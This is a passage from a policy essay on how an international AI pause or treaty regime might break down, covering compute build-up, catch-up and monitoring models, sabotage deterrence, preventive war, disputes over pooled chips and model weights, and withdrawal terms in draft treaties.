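A pause on training does not by itself stop factories from making chips or researchers from improving algorithms. Suppose the number of chips doubles every six months and algorithms improve threefold a year. After two years there are 2⁴ = 16 times as many chips, and each does the work of 3² = 9. A developer who restarts then has 16 × 9 = 144 times its old effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If the regime stops only chip production, the factor is 9, and if it stops only research, the factor is 16. If it stops both, the developer resumes where it left off.

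The threefold figure is uncertain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition model to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months since 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for language models halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the efficiency gain had reached about fourfold a year.

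| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain in one year | Gain in two years | With 16 times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hernandez and Brown** | 1.7 | 2.8 | 45 |
| **Ho and colleagues, slow end** | 1.8 | 3.3 | 52 |
| **Ho and colleagues, central** | 2.8 | 8 | 128 |
| **Amodei** | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| **Ho and colleagues, fast end** | 5.3 | 28 | 446 |

All of these estimates predate 2026, and progress may have sped up since then because AI models now do more of the research. But researchers need experiments to test new algorithms, and some of those experiments are very large, so a ban on big training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress even if it didn't restrict research directly.

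Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict research but not ban chip manufacturing, so most of what built up under it would be hardware. Plan A would deliberately let hardware build up. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of the plan's authors, argues that extra chips would let members choose safer algorithms that need more computing power, and that chips are easier to guard than ideas. It also calls the unused chips "dry tinder" and warns that a breakdown could easily leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly warns that the excess could bring very fast progress once an agreement dissolves.

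A program with 144 times the effective compute progresses less than 144 times as fast. Gan assumes that quadrupling the chips used for research only doubles its pace, so 16 times the chips make it four times as fast. At full speed, the scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that can do all the engineering work in machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both sides pause at the starting point for a year, a program that then restarts at full speed needs 11.2 months. After a two-year pause, it needs 6.5 months. These figures include the growth in chips during the pause but not any improvement in algorithms.

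Gan's figure of 18 months is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project. The group's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but they give a one-in-ten chance that it would take more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the slowest. A state that broke out of MIRI's treaty would first have to reach Gan's starting point, and nobody knows how long that would take.

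A fast restart may be less dangerous in one respect. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, a single company that pauses for 12 months moves through the later stages faster when it resumes, so it spends fewer months running each dangerous model. The pause adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the company waits, and the faster progress then cuts it by 0.201, on a scale where 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. But the calculation treats moving from one level of capability to the next as equally dangerous at any speed, which people who worry about unused chips doubt. It also doesn't include a rival.

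### How long a lead would last

Gan describes a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. The AI Futures Project thinks China gains a great deal from diffusion, by training its models on the outputs of American ones and by using algorithms that Americans discovered. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

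Catching up takes longer than the length of the lead because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap closes. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind when the leader stops. Its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, a rate that would close the gap in six months. With 50 points to go, it gains only 10 a month, and near the end almost all its gains come from its own research. It catches up after 12 months.

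If the gap is G, and each month the follower's own research covers a and diffusion from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ. For a catch-up time of 12 months, this formula implies that diffusion provides 58 per cent of the follower's progress at the start if the lead is eight months, 80 per cent if it is six months, and 94 per cent if it is four months. Gan didn't measure this share. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, a six-month lead implies 81 per cent.

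Now suppose both countries agree to pause. The gap between their best models stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower can catch up if it secretly resumes work. Catching up takes 12 months if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years.

Gan defines the response window as this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The leader must discover the breakout before the window closes. A government that checked only whether its rival's models had improved would see no change while its own time to react fell by half.

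### What the members would pay to watch each other

Monitoring has to make a secret breakout unprofitable without costing so much that the members would rather race. Gan assigns each country these payoffs, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This example uses assumed values. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the future is worth another 4. A country that advances undetected while the other pauses gets all the control, while countries that both pause or both advance expect half each. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.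 Without monitoring, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whatever the other does.

If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts and the violator's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a chance p of discovery, the average payoff from breaking out is 3.2 − 2.2p. This falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when p is about 32 per cent. So monitoring can deter a breakout even if two out of three would succeed. That may not reassure a government that fears losing everything. Limiting the chance of an undiscovered breakout to 10 per cent would reduce each side's payoff by about 5.2 at the start of the pause, far more than it gains from cooperating.

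The gain from cooperating is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, which is the most either country will pay for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys enough monitoring for one discovery every 18 months on average. At that rate, the chance of discovery reaches 32 per cent after 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the follower can catch up faster than that, the countries can't afford enough monitoring to deter it.

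| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries prefer to keep the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The catch-up time becomes longer than the critical window at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would agree to pay them, although Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

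The threat to restart also has to be believable. In this example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances is worth only 0.6.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says the date depends on the chosen inputs and is not a forecast. Changing one input at a time shifts the date considerably.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
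| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Chips double every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race** | 2.9 |

The model stops applying at month 31.8 because, from then on, the planned 36-month pause would end before the follower could catch up. Doubling Gan's full-speed scenario from 18 to 36 months hardly changes that date.

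The follower in the main example is surprisingly weak. Its own research achieves only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would, and the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. China almost certainly has much more than 1.7 per cent of American compute. Gan also tries stronger followers that are still six months behind. If the follower's own research is 27 per cent as fast as the leader's, which under the model's assumptions takes about 7 per cent of the leader's compute, it catches up in 9.1 months and cooperation can last until month 8. If its research is 42 per cent as fast, which takes about 18 per cent of the compute, it catches up in 7.6 months and cooperation fails after 2.5 months.

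A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could never start an agreement at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months. This weakens the case that an agreement would be easiest between equals, who would have similar things to give up.

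The model calculates how long the follower needs to catch up, but not how long the follower would have to respond to a breakout by the leader. Gan assumes this response window stays at 12 months. If it also shrinks as chips accumulate, it becomes too short first, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. But if the leader must complete the whole 18-month scenario to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation still ends at month 18.9.

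The time available to respond depends even more on what counts as losing. In the main example, the leader has lost once the follower's secret models overtake its frozen ones. Yet even if the leader waited out the full 36-month pause while the follower worked in secret, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower would have nobody to learn from, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. The short window therefore applies to a country that would be in danger as soon as its rival had better AI, for example because the rival could use that AI to disable the country's defences. A country that cared only about reaching the final stage first could wait much longer.

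Gan writes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. In the example, control is worth four times as much as survival. If it were worth less than twice as much, with the other numbers unchanged, a breakout would be worse for a country than mutual restraint, and racing would be worse than waiting. Neither country would then have a reason to advance, even unmonitored. If control were worth about two to two and two-thirds times as much as survival, each country would want to break out if its rival paused but would rather wait than race. A scramble therefore requires governments that care a great deal about who controls advanced AI.

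A government that is more afraid of AI is easier to cheat, at least by a rival that is less afraid. Gan's scenario gives a race an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. At that level, the leader would rather let a cheating rival win than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. In the main example, matching each other's safety research would extend the period of cooperation.

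The price of monitoring covers the resources it uses but not the secrets countries lose to inspection. If each country valued this loss at 0.3, a fifth of its gain from cooperating, it would pay at most 1.2 for monitoring. The critical window would rise to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end around month 12. A country that expected inspections to expose its military secrets might value the loss above 1.5 and refuse to join.

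Secrets that inspectors expose may also help the rival catch up. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so leaks that sped up diffusion would shorten the window. Plan A's openness has a similar drawback. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a secret project could use about 38 per cent of all progress if members published their research, and about 7 per cent if they kept it under tight security.

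Members also cannot have as much monitoring as they want. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research before they could be used. One of the more promising is to check a data centre's records by rerunning some of its declared work, but this requires a second data centre that both sides trust. They noted that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so the methods available soonest may also reveal the most about the sites being inspected.

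### When nobody is monitoring

After a regime fails, nobody is monitoring, so the cost of monitoring no longer matters. With Gan's payoffs and no chance of discovery, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race. Trust doesn't prevent this, because a country would advance even if it were certain its rival would pause. In the earlier Stag Hunt, by contrast, a group would hold back without an authority if it was two-thirds sure its neighbour would too.

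Countries that valued control less could hold back if they trusted each other, but each would need to know how soon it could detect and answer a breakout. Suppose a government needs four months to discover that a rival has restarted and another two to resume its own development. If the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of a pause, the government restarts with six months to spare. Two years into the pause, the same response would come about a week too late.

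A failed regime also no longer has a planned date for restarting development. Under an agreed pause, the leader restarts on the planned date even if it has not detected any cheating, so a follower that starts cheating six months earlier has only six months to gain from it. Without that date, nothing limits how far behind a government may fall if it keeps waiting.

This danger would be greatest for a government that tried to maintain its restraint after the regime ended. If a member withdraws openly, as states usually have from arms agreements, the leading country can restart the same day without waiting for proof. It then keeps most of its lead, but both sides race with the chips that accumulated during the pause. In Gan's scenario, two countries that had paused for two years at the starting point could both finish the remaining stretch in about six and a half months.

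A secret program could also be much larger once inspectors had left. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate by the author's colleague that a competent Chinese project hidden from a working Plan A could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. If inspections stopped, a state that owned 10 per cent could use all of it, which is 20 times as much. The essay also puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent, and the chance that a secret project overtakes it, or is on course to, at around 20 per cent. These are guesses, but they come from people who support the plan and have no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

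Monitoring would be hard to restart after a gap. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from a known starting point, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. If nobody watched the chips for a year, returning inspectors would have to find them again, much as the IAEA must now look for Iran's enriched uranium. Inspectors could begin counting chips at declared sites as soon as the members let them in.

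The model has two countries, both with chips. Some members of a real regime would have few or none, either because they never had many or because a joint project kept their chips abroad. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger computing projects take longer to go from start to usable products. A state that had to build large data centres before training anything would be unlikely to finish within six months, or even 12. It would have to rely on an ally that had kept its chips, or respond in some way other than restarting.

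## Would former members strike first, or seize what the regime had held?

A government that could not restart its own AI programme in time might still try to stop its rival's. Karl Mueller thinks such a preventive attack is the most relevant path from an AI race to war. His essay appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means range from missiles to hacking and assassination.

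The failure of an AI regime could also create Posen's two conditions for a severe security dilemma: offensive forces that look like defensive ones, and an advantage for the attacker. It could start a race for whatever the regime had left behind.

### What a restart would look like from outside

The same data centre can train a model that schedules freight, designs medicines, tests other models for safety or plans air raids. In the RAND collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian versions look alike and it is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology also has peaceful and military uses, but nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. To judge the purpose of an AI model,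 an inspector would need to see its code, its training data, and how companies and the army used it.

Suppose a government restarts AI development only because it fears cyberattacks. It wants a model that will find the flaws in its own software before an enemy does, but the same model can find the flaws in the enemy's software and would probably speed up AI research too. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on sabotage between AI rivals, points out that a model expected to lead the world at programming is likely to bring new abilities in AI development. Developers cannot predict such abilities well, and can extend them after training. So even an honest government could not be certain what its restart would produce.

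Neighbours could at least see how big the restart was. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the most advanced data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. But heat doesn't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a stronger model. A government could signal modest aims by running only a tenth of its chips, but it would then fall behind any rival that ran all of its own. The groups Posen studied faced the same choice between looking harmless and staying safe.

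Governments may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

### Would inspection records reassure anyone?

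A regime that had worked for years would leave detailed records of who owned which chips and how they had used them. At first these records should calm people. A government might think there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret programme. If inspectors who would find such a programme 60 per cent of the time find nothing, the government should lower its estimate to about 15 per cent.

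The reassurance doesn't last once the inspectors have left. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the rival will start a secret programme, the estimate is back to 30 per cent after four months and passes 50 per cent in the eleventh. (All these figures are invented.)

Gaps in the records can also alarm people. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 without having accounted for all the chemical and biological agents it had once made. American and British leaders later treated the gaps as evidence of hidden stocks. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no such stocks, but the two countries invaded in March 2003 and found none either. Their leaders had other reasons for war, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. Still, a regime that counted millions of chips would almost certainly end with some unaccounted for, if only through breakage and clerical error.

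The records would also list the location of every large cluster, and perhaps its layout and power supply. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that human inspectors may pick up secrets. Data centres can't move, so their locations would stay useful for targeting for years after the records of their activity had gone out of date. The great powers could find most of the sites by satellite anyway, so the records would matter less to them than to smaller members.

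Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks) arrives, when nobody knows how close their rivals are. She concludes that a fast, open race might be safer than a slow, murky one. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous because it makes developers cut corners on safety. A scramble after a regime failed would combine both dangers, since the members would be racing with large stocks of chips and outdated information about their rivals.

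### Could the first state to build superintelligence dominate the rest?

Attacking early makes most sense if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, as Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. They expect that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would quickly develop better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and would keep inventing new ones faster than anyone could respond. It might even escape nuclear retaliation. China and the United States are probably only months apart in AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja think that a small lead could grow very fast in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

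James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains how declining groups come to fight, doubts that any such advantage would hold against a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that a state could escape retaliation only by destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons at once or by stopping nearly everything the rival launched. To destroy them, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and hit them together in an operation nobody could rehearse. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. A real plan would have backups, but the planners could not test whether these were good enough.

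The rival could also make its launchers harder to target by adding decoys or by moving the launchers at random, since no intelligence can predict random choices made in secret. Fearon notes a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled in along drug routes. AI may design a new weapon in an afternoon, but factories have to build it and soldiers have to learn to use it, so a rival would have some time to respond.

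Fearon's example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside those of its enemies but whose nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. The example also shows the limits of his argument, because a member of a failed AI regime with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally would lack this protection, and a rival could overpower it with less than a decisive strategic advantage. Even among nuclear powers, Fearon accepts that an AI disabling only one side's military communications could greatly help conventional attacks for a time.

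Rendall and colleagues report a deeper objection, that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated this. If AI could do anything that physics allows, he wrote, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. His case is strongest for the first years after a breakthrough, when new weapons still have to be built and people trained to use them. He takes no position on whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

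But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller thinks their beliefs about AI matter more for peace than its real abilities. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) list three things a rival would have to believe before it saw a threat to its survival: that AI could give a country the power to crush other states, that the United States was on course to get that power, and that Washington would use it. If the rival gives these a 50, 40 and 30 per cent chance, each assuming the ones before it, it puts the chance of all three at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6 per cent.

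That danger may be enough to make the rival attack. Suppose being crushed would be 20 times as bad for the rival as the war it would start by attacking. If an attack is sure to work, attacking is the better choice whenever the danger is above 5 per cent. If the attack has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and the rival waits. Even partial reassurance can make a difference. Persuading the rival that the chance of American aggression is 20 per cent instead of 30 would reduce the danger from 6 per cent to 4, and the rival would hold back even if the attack were sure to work.

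But Patell and Guest identify two reasons why such reassurance is hard to give. The penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial once AI has made a state far richer and stronger. And the leaders who make the promise may leave office, or change their minds once domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest make no assumptions about an earlier regime. A state that had just cheated on a treaty would find it even harder to persuade others, though one that had withdrawn openly, with the notice the treaty required, could say that it had kept its word.

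Leaders might also do nothing because they didn't take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers today to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. Former members of a regime would lack this protection, because their governments would have spent years forbidding superintelligence and explaining to their citizens why it was dangerous.

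### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. A state might escalate from covertly corrupting a rival's training runs to openly launching cyberattacks on its data centres, then bombing them, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds.

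States could fall back on this proposal if a treaty failed, since it needs neither inspectors nor trust. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as one possible default for the world, and cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. It holds that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. None of the three precedents was mutual, since each target could do little to its attackers' nuclear programmes.

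Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that observing this progress is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. MIRI adds that progress towards automated research is gradual, so a developer can approach the forbidden line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten attacks over a line it could not monitor until inspections began.

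Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. They also think fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

Former members of a regime would start with an advantage that MIRI's critique leaves out, which is that they would all know the old limits. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. Similarly, a rival that kept its training runs below the old ceiling would send a recognisable signal, at least while others could estimate the size of its runs.

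MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage only delays a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from its last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably disabled only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulation exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. The sample is small, and players in a simulation do not face the real consequences of an attack.

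If sabotage is unreliable, the threat of it may not deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and another RAND colleague pointed out that a state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on. If success is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10, carrying on is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than nine times in ten. If the rival would also do 50 worth of damage to other targets, sabotage has to work only four times in ten. The need to deter therefore pushes the threatening state towards attacks on power grids, ports or armies, which are much more likely to lead to war.

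Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Threats would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection, and its willingness to spend would show the others what it intended. This claim is more modest than the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction suggests. It is also plausible, because even a few months' delay is valuable to a government that needs that time to restart.

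Their answer on secrecy is weaker. Critics had complained that a victim may not know who sabotaged it, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that this doesn't matter, because the prospect of failure is a deterrent no matter who causes the failure. But they also say that early attacks would show a rival that it had crossed a line. That works only if the victim knows it was attacked and can guess why. The guess might be easy with two powers, but with five or six former members, a victim could blame the wrong government or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage.

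Threats of sabotage also create a security dilemma. A state that fears an attack on its data centres has to guard them better, but Hendrycks and Khoja would have other states read heavy protection as a sign of hostile intent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an American research agenda, calls the lack of a strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap, and recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions. Some experts want states to threaten sabotage while others want the United States to threaten anyone who carries it out, and both groups describe their threats as defensive.

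Protecting AI projects against covert sabotage may also make the remaining threats more violent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable.

### What nuclear weapons would prevent

Open strikes on another nuclear power's data centres seem unlikely. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of these countries had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

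Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to accept more risk can beat one with a stronger army. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may accept a great deal of risk. But if Fearon is right about how hard it is to disarm a nuclear power, that government would be wrong, and would have little reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name Russia as a country that might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI. By Fearon's argument, however, Russia would be among the countries with the least to fear, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

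Nuclear weapons do less to prevent small attacks. Karl Mueller is certain that below some threshold, a limited or deniable attack has little chance of provoking a nuclear reply, though neither side may know in advance where that threshold is. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack air bases there, including some that housed nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The two countries were already at war, but the case suggests that the threshold can be quite high.

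Striking first would not bring the usual advantage of a surprise attack either, because it would wreck a rival's data centres but leave its missiles, and the rival could then wreck the attacker's data centres in return. The state losing the race would mind this exchange least. In a note, Karl Mueller compares the exchange to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. The temptation to strike therefore falls mainly on the losing state and grows as that state falls further behind, as in the commitment problem. A leading state could also attack to keep its lead, but it would have more AI to lose than its victim.

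### What the regime would leave behind

In Yugoslavia, neighbouring groups fought over rifles and artillery. Whether former members of an AI regime could fight over an asset depends on who holds it and whether it can be copied.

| | Who physically holds it | Can members copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled chips** | The country where the data centres stand | No |
| **Keys that can disable chips, if the regime used them** | The regime's technical staff | Yes, but whoever changes them first can lock out the others |
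| **Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model** | Whoever runs the servers, and anyone who has taken a copy | Yes |
| **Cameras and sensors** | The country they were watching | No |
| **Chip registry and inspection reports** | The technical body and probably its main members | Yes |
| **Inspectors' knowledge** | The inspectors, who go home | Yes, by telling others |
| **Trained staff** | Nobody, though governments can restrict travel | No, but other states can hire them |

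The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would leave little to seize, since members would keep their own chips, but a joint project is more dangerous. Suppose its data centres hold 100 units of compute in country A, and A and B have kept 5 units each. When the project breaks up, A can shut B out and have 105 units to B's 5. That is an advantage of 21 to one, compared with three to two for the side that captured the depot of 500 rifles in the earlier example.

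B could not carry the chips away without invading, since a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips weighs around 1,600 tonnes with its servers, enough to fill some 80 lorries. But B could try to destroy them. If it destroyed 90 units, A's advantage would fall to three to one. If quadrupling the chips used for research doubles its pace, as Gan assumes, A's research would then be 1.7 times as fast as B's instead of 4.6 times. So B has reason to attack chips it cannot capture, and A has reason to expect this. If the chips were in a small country that neither power controlled, each would instead have a reason to get there before the other, much as Posen described.

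Taiwan's chip factories would matter even more than the pool. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. The factories would never have belonged to the regime, but it would have limited what anybody could do with the chips, so its failure would make control of Taiwan more valuable to both sides. But fighting might easily wreck the factories, so an invader could not count on getting any chips from them.

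If the regime had built controls into the chips, whoever held the keys could win without striking or seizing anything. One country could house chips that someone elsewhere could switch off, much as Ukraine housed Soviet warheads controlled from Moscow. Giving each member a copy of the keys would help only a little, because one member could use its copy to change the keys and lock the others out. The first to do this could gain a great deal, in secret and within minutes.

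Members could avoid a fight over the model weights by copying them. Even a trillion-parameter model takes up only one or two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast chips, which governments can track, with weights, which thieves can steal. But the copies wouldn't make the members equal, since B could run only one instance for every 21 that A ran.

Members would also have reasons to copy the model early. Stealing 500 rifles leaves a depot visibly short, but copying a model leaves the original on the server, so no member could be sure which of the others had a copy. Any member that expected the project to fail would want a copy before the host could cut off access or delete the original. If the others found out, they would have good reason to copy the model too, and the project might fail because its members had prepared for its failure. Lake and Rothchild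 expected the same of groups that arm while their government still works.

The more serious harm would fall on everybody. Fearon thinks the main danger from advanced AI is that it could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and that the United States and China share an interest in preventing this. Each member that copied the model would give a thief or a careless official another chance to release it, and nobody could recall the copies afterwards. Even members that trusted each other as little as Serbs and Croats did in 1991 would be safer if they agreed on who could hold the model and how to guard it.

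The staff could also spread the regime's knowledge. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. They and the governments of Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which opened in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of these scientists to do civilian research. Few are known to have worked on weapons for other states, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the money. AI researchers would be harder to retain this way because many more employers would want them, and they could resume much of their old work in any country with enough chips.

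## Can a regime be designed so that its failure does not set off a scramble?

The founders of an AI security regime could decide in advance how much warning a departing member must give and what it may take with it. They could also build chips with limits that would still work after members stopped cooperating. Each measure would slow a scramble in some circumstances and encourage one in others. The two written proposals for how a member would leave a treaty show this problem, because they make nearly opposite choices.

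### Two ways out of a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make it very hard for a member to leave with the means to build dangerous AI. The treaty has no end date. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a condition common in arms treaties, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must satisfy inspectors that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must either send its chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines to a place the Executive Council approves or disable them permanently.

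The departing state would also remain exposed to what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member could take such action on credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence, but except in emergencies the member would have to try sanctions and similar pressure first. It could not use the action to gain territory or change a government, and it would have to announce what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues say the demand to give up equipment goes further than anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They want it because one country leaving to race might lead others to do the same.

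Finke proposes a treaty that lasts five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

He chose a four-month notice period by imagining a country outside the treaty that had been far behind, acquired enough chips to match the leading members, and begun to build a data centre. Members would need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead of that country. The quickest plans for the largest data centres allow 12 months, but developers have finished one frontier site in about four. Finke notes that roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

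| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Unlimited | Five years, perhaps seven |
| **Notice** | 12 months | Four months |
| **What a departing state keeps** | No large clusters or advanced chip-making machines | Everything |
| **Its position afterwards** | Others may use force to stop dangerous work | Not specified |

Finke's four-month notice period suits a member that wants to leave, but a member that stays wants a long one because it has to prepare for what the departing member will do. Four months would be enough for a state with data centres ready to use, but a state that had to build one would need to match the fastest construction on record.

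None of the eight agreements Finke surveyed sets criteria for when the treaty as a whole should end. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal has been reached, so in practice the most dissatisfied member often decides when an agreement ends.

### Why strict terms encourage hiding, and short ones encourage preparation

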